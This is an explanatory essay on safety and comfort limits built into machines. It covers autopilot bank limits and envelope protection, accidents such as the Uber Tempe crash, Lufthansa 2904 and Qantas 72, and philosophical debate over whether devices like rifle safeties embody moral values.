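Passengers notice how quickly a load builds as well as how large it is. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, measured in metres per second cubed or in g per second. A person standing in the aisle can easily adjust to a steady 1.10 g, but may stumble if the extra load comes suddenly. Limiting the roll rate reduces jerk, because the load builds only as fast as the aircraft banks.

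The jerk can be small, as the Army manual's figures show. Rolling to 25 degrees at 3.5 degrees per second while holding altitude adds 0.10 g over about seven seconds. The load grows fastest at the end of the roll, when the jerk reaches about 0.03 g per second.

Researchers usually find acceptable values by exposing people to measured motion and asking how it feels. The engineer Lawrence Hoberock reviewed such work on ground vehicles in *A Survey of Longitudinal Acceleration Comfort Studies in Ground Transportation Vehicles* (1977). He concluded that most studies found accelerations of about 0.11 to 0.15 g acceptable in public transport, and that jerk above about 0.30 g per second was unacceptable. The turn in the Army example has roughly a tenth of that jerk. The comparison is only approximate, because Hoberock looked at vehicles speeding up and slowing down, often with standing passengers,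 whereas a banking aircraft mostly presses people into their seats.

In the 1970s, Larry Richards and Ira Jacobson of the University of Virginia gave airline passengers questionnaires in flight, asking how comfortable the ride was, how easily they could carry on with ordinary activities, and whether they would be willing to fly again. Passengers who find a ride uncomfortable may not fly again, so airlines have a commercial interest in gentle turns, whether or not their engineers care about passengers.

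ISO 2631-1, the international standard for measuring people's exposure to vibration, gives approximate comfort ranges for public transport. It describes average vibration, adjusted for the frequencies to which people are most sensitive, as not uncomfortable below 0.315 m/s² (about 0.03 g) and extremely uncomfortable above 2 m/s². These ranges are more useful for judging turbulence than for judging a single smooth turn. The standard sets no comfort limit, because what people will accept depends on how long the trip lasts and what they are trying to do. Even with measurements of how many people a given motion bothers, a designer has to decide what number is acceptable.

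### Discomfort in the US rule

US law mentions passengers' discomfort in its requirements for airliner autopilots. The rule is section 25.1329 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1329), and the eCFR publishes its current text under the title *Flight guidance system*. Such a system includes the autopilot, the automatic control of engine thrust, and the display that shows pilots how to steer.

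The rule limits transients, which are disturbances in an aircraft's controls or flight path that neither the crew's actions nor the weather explains. If the aircraft lurches as the autopilot switches on, that is a transient, whereas a bump from turbulence is not. The rule defines two grades by their effects on people and on safety:

| | Minor transient | Significant transient |
| --- | --- | --- |
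| People in the cabin | Some physical discomfort | Physical distress, possibly including non-fatal injuries |
| Safety margins | No significant reduction | May fall significantly |
| The pilots | Perhaps slightly more work, well within their abilities | More work and perhaps discomfort, but no need for exceptional skill or strength |
| When the rule allows it | When the system switches on or changes mode, and when it switches off in normal conditions | When it switches off after a failure or in rare, severe weather |

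The law therefore allows some discomfort in ordinary use and even injuries in unusual conditions, and it sets no limit in g or degrees per second for either case. The FAA's circular goes further by recommending that pilots be able to switch the autopilot on and off in normal conditions without any perceptible transient. A manufacturer need not follow the circular if it can show another way that it meets the rule. Much of the assessment depends on test pilots' judgement and experience with similar equipment.

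The circular also gives examples of how the FAA has classified autopilot failures. It has treated a failure as "major" if the deviation or the pilots' recovery from it might injure passengers, and it tells manufacturers to consider times when people may be walking about or "serving or consuming hot drinks". It has treated a failure as "hazardous", the next grade up, if the aircraft banks more than 60 degrees in cruise or more than 30 degrees within 1,000 feet of the ground. A load factor below zero, which throws unbelted people towards the ceiling, also counts as hazardous.

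To test failures that roll the aircraft during a turn, the manufacturer introduces the fault while the aircraft is banked. The pilot waits one second after recognising the problem before responding, and the bank should not pass 60 degrees. For faults in straight cruise, the wait is three seconds, because a pilot who is just monitoring the flight will be slower to react. Comfort limits apply when the autopilot is working, but these tests are meant to ensure that a failure is survivable, so they allow far steeper banks than the autopilot would ever command intentionally.

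### Comfort limits, structural limits and envelope protection

An airliner's structure can withstand much stronger manoeuvres than its passengers would find comfortable. US rules require a large airliner to withstand manoeuvres of up to 2.5 g, and down to −1 g at normal speeds, without permanent damage. The maker must also show that the structure can carry one and a half times those loads without breaking. A turn at 25 degrees of bank produces 1.10 g, well below the 2.5 g limit.

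Envelope protection is flight-control software that keeps an aircraft within safe speeds, angles and loads, even when a human is flying. It became practical in airliners with fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's inputs to computers that move the control surfaces. The FAA recommends setting the autopilot's speed limits at or inside those of the fly-by-wire system, so that the autopilot does not trigger the protections.

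| Limit | Typical figures | What it protects | When a pilot flies by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot comfort limit | 25° to 30° of bank, 0.2 g when levelling off | Passengers' comfort, along with some margin above the stall | Does not apply |
| Envelope protection | 67° of bank and 2.5 g on Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft | Control of the aircraft, and its structure | Still applies |
| Structural limit | 2.5 g and −1 g | The airframe | Still applies, but only envelope protection or the pilot's restraint enforces it |

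The comfort limit is the easiest of these for a pilot to override. US federal regulations (eCFR) require a quick-disconnect button for the autopilot on each pilot's control wheel or its equivalent, and pushing against the autopilot must not create a hazard. Envelope protection is harder to override, and Airbus and Boeing disagree about how hard it should be.

### Hard limits at Airbus, soft limits at Boeing

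A pilot cannot exceed a hard limit but can exceed a soft one by applying enough force to overcome its resistance. A revolver's heavy trigger pull is also a soft limit.

Airbus has used hard limits since the A320, which entered service in 1988. If the pilot banks beyond 33 degrees and lets go of the sidestick, the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees. If the pilot holds the sidestick fully to one side, the bank stops at 67 degrees. A level turn at that angle takes just over 2.5 g, which is close to the structural limit. The software also prevents the pilot from pulling more than 2.5 g or stalling the aircraft. Certain sensor or computer failures disable some or all of these protections.

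Boeing chose soft limits for the 777, which entered service in 1995. When the bank passes about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, and if the pilot lets go, the aircraft returns to 30 degrees or less. A pilot who pushes hard enough can keep rolling. The controls also become heavier as the aircraft nears a stall or flies too fast, but the pilot can overcome this force too. The FAA also uses "soft limits" in this sense for a mode in which the pilot steers through the autopilot, and it gives 35 degrees as a typical bank limit for that mode.

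Airbus argues that hard limits let pilots react faster. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest climb the wings can safely provide. In an aircraft without these limits, the pilot has to pull hard enough to miss the mountain but not so hard as to stall, and a frightened person may misjudge this.

Boeing holds that the pilot should have final authority, since designers cannot foresee every emergency and damaging an aircraft is acceptable if it prevents a crash. Supporters often cite a China Airlines 747 that fell into a dive over the Pacific in 1985. It pulled about 5 g during the recovery, twice what its structure was certified to take without damage, and landed with parts of its tail missing. But the dive happened partly because a tired crew let the aircraft roll out of control after an engine lost power, and envelope protection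 might have prevented it. Such emergencies are rare, so the case for each design depends heavily on which one is imagined. Both companies' aircraft have excellent safety records, but many other differences affect those records, so comparing them does not show which design is better.

In either design, a pilot flying by hand can turn sharply enough to throw drinks across the cabin. Neither Airbus's 67-degree bank angle nor Boeing's 35-degree one was chosen for passenger comfort, and both exceed the autopilot's normal limit.

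### When avoiding a collision comes first

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, called TCAS, that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry it, the two systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

The designers of TCAS assumed that pilots would begin the manoeuvre within five seconds at about 0.25 g, usually aiming for a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. If the danger grows and TCAS strengthens or reverses its instruction, they assumed a response within two and a half seconds at about 0.35 g. The initial 0.25 g is only a little above the 0.2 g at which the C-12's autopilot levels off. The later 0.35 g is much higher and can come just after a push in the opposite direction, which is hard on anyone standing in the aisle.

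On most airliners, pilots respond to a collision-avoidance command from TCAS by disconnecting the autopilot and flying the manoeuvre by hand, so the autopilot's comfort limits don't apply. On the Airbus A380 and some later Airbus models, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself, using a separate mode with more vertical authority than it has when levelling off normally.

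## When a built-in limit does not fit the situation

Airbus gave the A380's autopilot a separate mode for avoiding collisions because its engineers had foreseen that gentle manoeuvres would sometimes be dangerous. Designers do not foresee every such situation, and when one of their assumptions fails, a built-in limit can do harm while working exactly as specified. Critics of the Remington 700 rifle made a different complaint, that its safety mechanism was faulty.

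The assumptions behind a limit can fail in three ways. A limit that serves one value may interfere with another that matters more at that moment. The condition a machine senses may no longer match the condition its designers cared about. Or the limit may respond to false data.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat of the modified Volvo to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, used data the car recorded to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

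| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path; no response |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary and not in the car's path; no response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Stationary, or moving along the next lane; no response |
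| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane; no response |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer around it; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Bicycle | Operator turns the steering wheel |

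The car slowed slightly before the alarm because its planned route included a right turn. Most of the lost time came from how the software tracked objects, not from its limits. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not determine that Herzberg was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing.

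The limits took effect in the last 1.2 seconds. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk above 5 m/s³ (about 0.5 g per second). In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but she got no alert when it began. If the hazard remained, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact.

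Even without the one-second delay, the jerk cap would have kept the braking weak. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Starting from no braking, the car could have lost ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or about 8 mph. Uber later raised the jerk cap to 20 m/s³. With braking still capped at 7 m/s², the higher jerk cap would have slowed the car by about 16 mph, and a slower impact would have given Herzberg a better chance of surviving.

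Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes a similar explanation from Timothy Lee, a journalist at Ars Technica, that more cautious software is safer but less comfortable for passengers because it slams on the brakes unnecessarily more often.

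Comfort cannot be the whole explanation, because the braking cap was about five times the acceleration that Hoberock's survey found acceptable in public transport. Uber had also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months earlier. Needless hard braking is a safety problem too, since the driver behind may not stop in time. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say whether sudden braking caused any of these.

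Fewer false alarms mostly benefited Uber, its operators and the drivers behind its cars, while the risk fell on people who might step in front of the cars, and nobody had asked them. An autopilot's bank limit is easier to defend in this respect, because the same passengers get both the gentle turn and the slightly later arrival.

Uber also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

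The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in experimental software that often raises false alarms. It was more critical of the decision not to brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable, and concluded that this decision had increased the risk of testing on public roads. The distinction is fair, because a designer can defend waiting to see whether a hazard is real, but it is hard to see what value a gentle slowdown served once the software had computed that the car was going to hit someone.

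### Lufthansa 2904 and the meaning of "on the ground"

After landing, an airliner slows down using wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' airflow forwards. Either can be disastrous in flight, so Airbus programmed the A320 to deploy them only on the ground.

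The A320's software had to infer from sensors whether the aircraft was on the ground. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the reversers deployed only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers deployed under the same condition, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.

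On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, so the pilots flew about 20 knots faster than normal and banked slightly to the right against a crosswind. But the wind had shifted to a tailwind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The spoilers and reversers began to deploy only when the left landing gear compressed fully, nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died, and the other 68 people survived.

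Compressed shock absorbers are normally a good sign that an aircraft has landed. In Warsaw the aircraft was moving fast and leaning to one side, so its wings still carried much of its weight. The spoilers would have removed that lift and pressed the left leg down, but the software would not release them until the left leg was carrying a load. The software would also have released the spoilers if wheels on both sides had been turning quickly, but the left wheels were barely touching the wet runway, if at all.

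The Main Commission attributed the accident to the crew's incorrect decisions and actions. The tailwind was well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. But the commission added that the aircraft's design had restricted their use of the brakes, and that the manual contained too little information about how much extra runway a faster landing needs.

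A similar condition caused the opposite problem at Copenhagen in 2022. According to AIB Denmark's *Final Report A320 (CS-TNV), Copenhagen Denmark, 8 April 2022* (2024), an A320 bounced on landing after the crew had selected reverse thrust, and the captain decided to take off again. The engine software allowed a reverser to close only with weight on the wheels. The left wheels were in the air at that moment, so the left reverser stayed open as the aircraft climbed. The crew briefly lost full control before recovering and landing on one engine.

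### Qantas 72 and false readings

Airbus's envelope protection lowers the nose to prevent a stall when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, becomes too steep. A false reading in level cruise can trigger the same protection and throw people out of their seats.

A built-in limit did not fit the situation on 7 October 2008, when an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to a gap in how the flight-control computers checked their data. Three units measured the angle of attack, and the computers normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly differed from the other units, the computers ignored the new readings and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for a single false reading, or spike, but failed if the same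 unit produced another spike 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers went back to using live data.

The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when one unit began sending data spikes. Two minutes later, the computers acted on one of them and pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members suffered injuries, 12 of them serious. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts undone. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first.

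Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that the same pattern of spikes could not cause another dive. It had not found the problem in its original reviews, safety assessment and tests in 1991 and 1992. The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and the closely related A340s. It concluded that the failure was rare enough to meet the certification rules, which allow failures this severe if they are very unlikely.

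### The Airbus A320 recall of 2025

A more recent case, still under investigation, also involves corrupted flight-control data. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026) reproduces the US investigators' preliminary findings.

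Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) warned that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Energetic particles can change a stored value in a computer chip without damaging the chip. The affected part was the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes a notice to airlines in which Airbus identified a weakness in ELACs running software version L104. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

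European and US regulators ordered airlines to fix each affected aircraft before its next passenger flight. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* put the number of affected aircraft at around 6,000. For newer aircraft, the fix was essentially to undo a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, while some older ones needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix, according to *Single event upset*, a page from SIDC, Belgium's solar data centre.

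The speed of the repair suggests that the older software may have coped with this kind of fault. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor was astonished that somebody apparently "got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". This was an outsider's guess two days after the recall.

The official findings so far are more cautious. The preliminary text in Adam Report describes the ELAC's software design only as a "possible contributing factor", does not mention solar radiation, and says the investigation is continuing. EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026), an order from the European regulator, keeps the original requirements but redefines which computers are affected and accepts more types of replacement. None of these documents says that envelope protection caused the dive. The only resemblance to Qantas 72 may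 therefore be that bad data reached the elevators.

### Whether an override would have helped

These accidents are an obvious argument for always letting a human override a built-in limit. The argument is strongest for Warsaw, where the pilots knew they needed to brake but could not bypass the software. The Main Commission recommended that Airbus study a way for pilots to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency, whatever the sensors indicated.

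The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what an override would have changed. The crew set the reverser levers to full about 1,110 metres along the runway, about 410 metres before the left leg compressed. If the spoilers and reversers had responded then, and the aircraft had slowed at the average rate it later achieved, it would still have run off the end, but at about 50 knots instead of 72, with half as much energy to absorb. An override might well have saved lives, though abandoning the landing would have been better.

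The override in Tempe did not prevent the crash. The operator could have taken control at any moment by braking or steering, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react. But her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked up about one second before the impact.

Uber shares the blame with the operator, because its engineers were relying on her as the main safeguard during the one-second delay, in conditions that made her unlikely to be ready. Research on automation consistently finds that people are bad at watching for rare failures and get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company had also recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it seldom checked the videos that would have shown whether they were watching the road.

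On Qantas 72, no pilot could have overridden a command that lasted less than two seconds, which is less time than the FAA's cruise tests allow for a response. A different kind of override, shutting down the faulty unit, might have helped. The unit kept sending spikes until somebody did this, and two minutes passed between the first spikes and the first dive. But the crew faced a stream of mostly false warnings, and Airbus did not supply instructions for this fault until after the accident.

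The JetBlue dive was also too short for the pilots to do much. The autopilot stayed on throughout and corrected the flight path after four or five seconds, according to an early official account in AeroInside. Disconnecting the autopilot would not have bypassed the suspect computer, because the pilot's sidestick commands also pass through the ELACs.

People can also use overrides by mistake. An override that lets a pilot deploy the reversers when the sensors wrongly indicate flight could also let the pilot deploy them in flight. The A320's conditions were meant to prevent reversers from deploying in the air, as one did in 1991 on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing away from Bangkok. All 223 people on board died. The cause was a mechanical or electrical failure, not pilot error. An override would therefore need its own protection against accidental use, such as a guarded switch, and a crew would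 need to find and operate it in the few seconds after a bad landing.

Uber and Airbus mostly responded to these accidents by changing their limits. Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard to soften a crash it could not avoid. Airbus rewrote the check on angle-of-attack readings. Such changes help when a situation happens again, even if the human is distracted or too slow. They don't help in a situation nobody has thought of yet, where an override is most valuable if there is time to use it.

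Anyone judging how strict a limit should be has to allow for a bias in the evidence. Investigators write hundreds of pages about a limit that contributed to a death, but nobody opens an inquiry when a limit works as intended, such as by keeping spoilers shut at 10,000 feet. The ATSB reported one dive of this kind in 28 million flight hours, but it had no count of the stalls that the same protection had prevented. Flight recorders can show how often a protection activates, but not how many of those flights would otherwise have crashed.

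Uber shortened the delay in stages before removing it altogether, watching for the unnecessary hard braking that the delay was meant to prevent. The company told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. By then, however, it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, so the result is weak evidence of how often the car would have braked unnecessarily at the speed it was traveling in Tempe.

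## Whether a device can carry a moral value

After the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers changed the cars' braking limits, which gave pedestrians more protection. Philosophers disagree about whether the cars themselves then carried a different moral value or whether only the engineers held values.

### The case for neutrality

Value neutrality, the view that only people carry values and devices do not, is common among engineers and the general public but rare among philosophers of technology. The philosopher Heyndels notes that explicit defences of it are hard to find, with Joseph Pitt as a clear exception. Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014) takes its title from a US National Rifle Association slogan and argues for the idea behind it.

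Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. A value therefore needs a valuer, and a rifle's safety catch cannot endorse anything. Miller disagrees with Pitt but reconstructs his argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*. The argument is that if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could find those values by examining the artefacts. Since people cannot, artefacts contain values only in a trivial sense or not at all.

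Pitt argues that nobody can find the values in a device, using an imagined blueprint of a road overpass as his example. The blueprint gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and he sees no principled way to pick out either number as a human value. The same applies to an autopilot, where a 30-degree bank limit is one line of code among many and nothing in that line shows more concern for passengers than the lines around it.

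A device carries values in a trivial sense if its designer had to weigh one thing against another. An engineer choosing between two ways of casting a concrete ceiling, for example, balances cost against safety, and the ceiling reflects the choice. Every human decision involves such a balance, so calling the ceiling value-laden in this sense means only that a person designed it.

The view that devices are morally neutral is also supported by how one object can serve opposite ends. A knife can peel an orange for a starving person or kill an innocent person. A rifle safety can keep a hunter from shooting his friend, but also keep a sniper from giving himself away with an accidental shot before his victim appears. This is so even though the safety is supposed to be an easier case for the view that devices carry values, because its whole purpose is protective.

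Traditional ethics takes an even stricter view, holding that only agents and their acts can be morally good or bad, as Kroes and Verbeek explain in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), a collection that includes Pitt's paper. On this view, calling a speed bump morally good or morally neutral is a category mistake.

A defender of neutrality can still admit that devices matter. *Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon 2021) describes a weak version of neutrality that Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn proposed. They imagined a terrorist pressing a button on a suitcase that he believes contains an atomic bomb. If it does, ten million people die; otherwise, nobody is hurt. The bomb's presence makes an enormous difference to how people should judge his act, but Peterson and Spahn need not say that the bomb has a value of its own. They could likewise accept that a firing-pin block makes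 dropping a rifle less serious.

### Miller's reply

Miller thinks Pitt confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can see it. A blind woman may love archery and collect mementos of great archers without being able to recognise a good archer shooting in front of her. He also thinks people can often find the values. Sometimes the design documents state them. The documents for a computer game meant to teach girls to program, for example, listed gender equity among its aims.

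Miller offers a test for cases without such documents. A device embodies a value if it performs a function that involves that value, if performing the function well requires certain physical features, and if nothing else reasonably explains those features. A rifle safety easily meets all three conditions. Preventing accidental shots clearly involves a value, doing so requires a part that blocks the mechanism, and there is hardly any other reason to put such a part in a rifle.

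The bank limit does less well on Miller's test because it both preserves a margin above the stall and keeps passengers comfortable. The test would let someone say that the limit serves safety or comfort, but not attribute the number to comfort in particular. The limit may still embody comfort, since Miller says that passing the test is enough for embodying a value, not that it is necessary.

His best argument is that what people build can outlast both their opinions and their lives. Engineers could feasibly have made the New York subway accessible when they first designed it, but doing so now is close to impossible. A rifle made in 1962 still blocks its trigger in the way its designer chose, whatever the designer later came to think about guns. Pitt could answer that only the effects of the value have lasted. That is a fair answer, but it leaves him with a value that nobody need still hold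 and that still determines what happens when a branch presses the trigger. The disagreement is then partly about what "value" means.

### Winner, Latour and Verbeek

The best-known example of a value in a structure is the low overpasses on Long Island's parkways. In a 1980 essay, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the planner Robert Moses had built them unusually low so that buses could not pass under them. This would make it hard for Black New Yorkers, who were more likely to depend on buses, to reach the beaches. Historians have disputed both Moses's motive and whether the bridges had this effect, and Miller treats the story as true only for the sake of argument. The story still illustrates Winner's useful distinction between values that belong to a whole kind of technology and values that belong only to particular examples. Someone can accept his account of Moses without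 thinking that overpasses in general are racist.

The sociologist Bruno Latour was more interested in the jobs that people hand over to things, which he called delegation. In a 1992 essay he described a car that sounded an alarm until he fastened his seat belt. He had wanted to drive without the belt, but he could not stand the noise and gave in. He also wrote that the owners of a building can nag visitors to shut the door, pay a porter to do it, or fit a spring that closes it behind polite and rude visitors alike. Similarly, a grip safety means the shooter does not have to remember to make the gun safe when he puts it down.

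Latour thought that people who complain about moral decline overlook how much morality they have delegated to devices. He also thought that a device changes the person holding it. *Concealed Carry, Agency, and Attention in a Technocratic Context* (Vera, 2023) quotes his remark that "You are different with a gun in your hand".

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek builds on this idea, arguing that devices help shape what people perceive and what choices they think they have. His main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. By measuring the fold at the back of a fetus's neck, the scan presents the fetus as a possible patient and gives the parents a decision to make, and even declining the scan becomes a decision. Rifle safeties have had a similar but smaller effect, since a hunter who climbs a fence with the safety off can now be asked to justify it.

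Miller sympathises with Verbeek but doubts that such arguments will persuade anyone who has had a different experience. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service, in a non-combat job, and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager felt like becoming a superhero. Both reports may be accurate, which makes it hard to say how the gun itself affects people.

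In his chapter for Kroes and Verbeek's collection, Verbeek says that speed bumps are not moral agents by themselves and that morality takes shape between people and things, so he is not claiming that a value is in the device itself. His view fits the rifle safety reasonably well, but it leaves open whether a safety catch lying in a drawer carries a value.

### Intended, embodied and realised value

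Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, both philosophers at Delft University of Technology, give a more exact account in the same collection. They begin by distinguishing the kinds of value a device could have. An object has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is useful only for getting something else. Its value is intrinsic if it depends only on the object itself, and extrinsic if it depends on the object's relations to other things. A daughter can treasure her mother's wedding ring for its own sake, but only because it was her mother's, so the ring's value can be both final and extrinsic.

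Van de Poel and Kroes accept that devices have no intrinsic moral value. A device is more than a lump of matter only because people made it for a purpose, so any value it has as a device must depend on people. They therefore agree with much of Pitt's position but, unlike him, they claim that a device can have a final value through its relation to the people who designed it.

They then separate three things that may or may not go together. The intended value is what the designers hoped to build in. The embodied value is what they succeeded in building in. The realised value is what comes about when people use the device. A device embodies a value if it meets two conditions:

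1. Its designed properties can achieve the value, or contribute to it, in suitable circumstances.
2. Its designers designed it for that value.

Van de Poel and Kroes add that the device must be able to serve the value because somebody designed it to, not by coincidence.

Their clearest example of a device that carries a moral value is a sea dike. Its purpose is to keep the land behind it from flooding, which is almost the same thing as keeping the people there safe. A knife, by contrast, is for cutting. Cutting bread may help someone stay healthy, but health is not part of the knife's purpose. Similarly, a museum may use a hygrometer to protect its paintings, but the hygrometer's purpose is just to measure humidity.

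A device can embody a value that is not its main purpose. A chemical plant exists to make chemicals, but it can also embody safety if its designers made accidents unlikely. Similarly, the autopilot's job is to steer, and if it embodies passengers' comfort, it does so through how it steers.

Van de Poel and Kroes argue that a speed bump embodies road safety, even on a racetrack where it adds excitement, because its designers shaped it to slow cars down. In their view, the setting affects which value people realise, so the racetrack example doesn't show that the bump's value comes from its setting.

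### Working, defective and unused safeties

The table applies this account to rifles. The value in each case is the safety of people near the gun.

| Case | Intended? | Embodied? | Realised? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A working safety is on when a branch presses the trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A working safety is on a rifle whose owner never switches it on | Yes | Yes | No |
| A working safety is on a rifle that never leaves its box | Yes | Yes | No |
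| A badly designed safety cannot hold the trigger | Yes | No | No |
| A dummy catch is there for looks | No | No | No |
| A cheap spring happens to make the trigger too heavy for a branch to pull | No | No | Yes |

Good intentions alone do not put a value into a device, as the badly designed safety and a similar example from van de Poel and Kroes show. People have reason to cherish pacemakers because designers made them to save lives. They would have no reason to cherish a pacemaker so badly designed that it was likely to kill its user, although they might still admire what the designer was trying to do.

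Real defects are harder to classify. If one rifle leaves the factory with a cracked catch, it seems natural to say that the model embodies safety but this copy does not. This is Winner's distinction again. The dispute over the Remington 700, however, was about the model itself. Owners blamed a design that dirt could disrupt, and Remington blamed poor maintenance.

Van de Poel and Kroes suggest identifying the value a device embodies by asking what happens when people use it properly. If proper use of a Remington included keeping the trigger perfectly clean, its safety catch may have embodied the value of safety after all, and the owners were using the rifle improperly. Van de Poel and Kroes see the danger that a designer could pass this test by assuming a kind of use that nobody can be expected to keep up. Hunting rifles are used in rain and mud, so a fair standard of proper use has to allow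 for some dirt.

The account also makes embodying a value a yes-or-no matter, whereas engineers would measure a failure rate. A safety that fails once in a million uses and one that fails once in a hundred both contribute to safety, so both would seem to embody the value, even though only the first is reliable enough for a rifle.

The values a whole rifle embodies depend on what its makers designed it for. A hunting or target rifle is probably like the knife, in that it is designed to fire a bullet accurately and the good or bad that follows is a separate matter. An infantry rifle is harder to treat this way, because its designers had human targets in mind. Yet it also has a safety, which helps make it an effective weapon because a soldier can carry it loaded without shooting the man in front. So a part can embody concern for some people's safety even when the machine is designed to kill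 others. Van de Poel and Kroes give no method for combining these values into a verdict on the whole rifle, and it isn't clear that a combined verdict would mean anything.

### Klenk on what a device lets people do

The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks that this account relies too much on what designers had in mind. Tollon, who largely agrees with him, sets out the objections. Intentions are hard to discover, especially when the designer is dead and left no documents. They also cannot change afterwards, so the value a device gets from them can disappear but never become a different one, even if people find an entirely new use for the device. And if the designer's intentions determine whether a device carries a value, it is tempting to conclude, as Pitt does, that the value was always in the designer's head rather than in the device.

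Identical objects pose the hardest problem for Van de Poel and Kroes's view. Suppose one gunmaker develops a safety catch to save lives, and another copies it exactly because he likes how it looks. Van de Poel and Kroes would have to say that only the first catch embodies safety, though the two are physically identical and both would stop a snagged branch from firing the rifle.

Klenk proposes looking instead at affordances, an idea from the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is something that an object makes possible for a particular kind of user, as a chair affords sitting to an adult and perhaps shelter to a cat. On Klenk's account, a device embodies a positive value if it enables actions that people have reason to welcome, and a negative value if it enables actions they have reason to oppose. A chair affords sitting even when it is empty, so a device can carry its value without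 anyone using it. The two identical catches therefore carry the same value, and the safety carries the same value in its box as in the field.

Tollon adds that affordances differ in force. An AK-47 and a small handgun both make it possible to kill, but he considers the AK-47 more demanding because its designers made it as lethal as they could. Gun safety devices vary in the same way. A shooter can ignore a loaded-chamber indicator, but he can't fire a gun with a grip safety unless he presses it.

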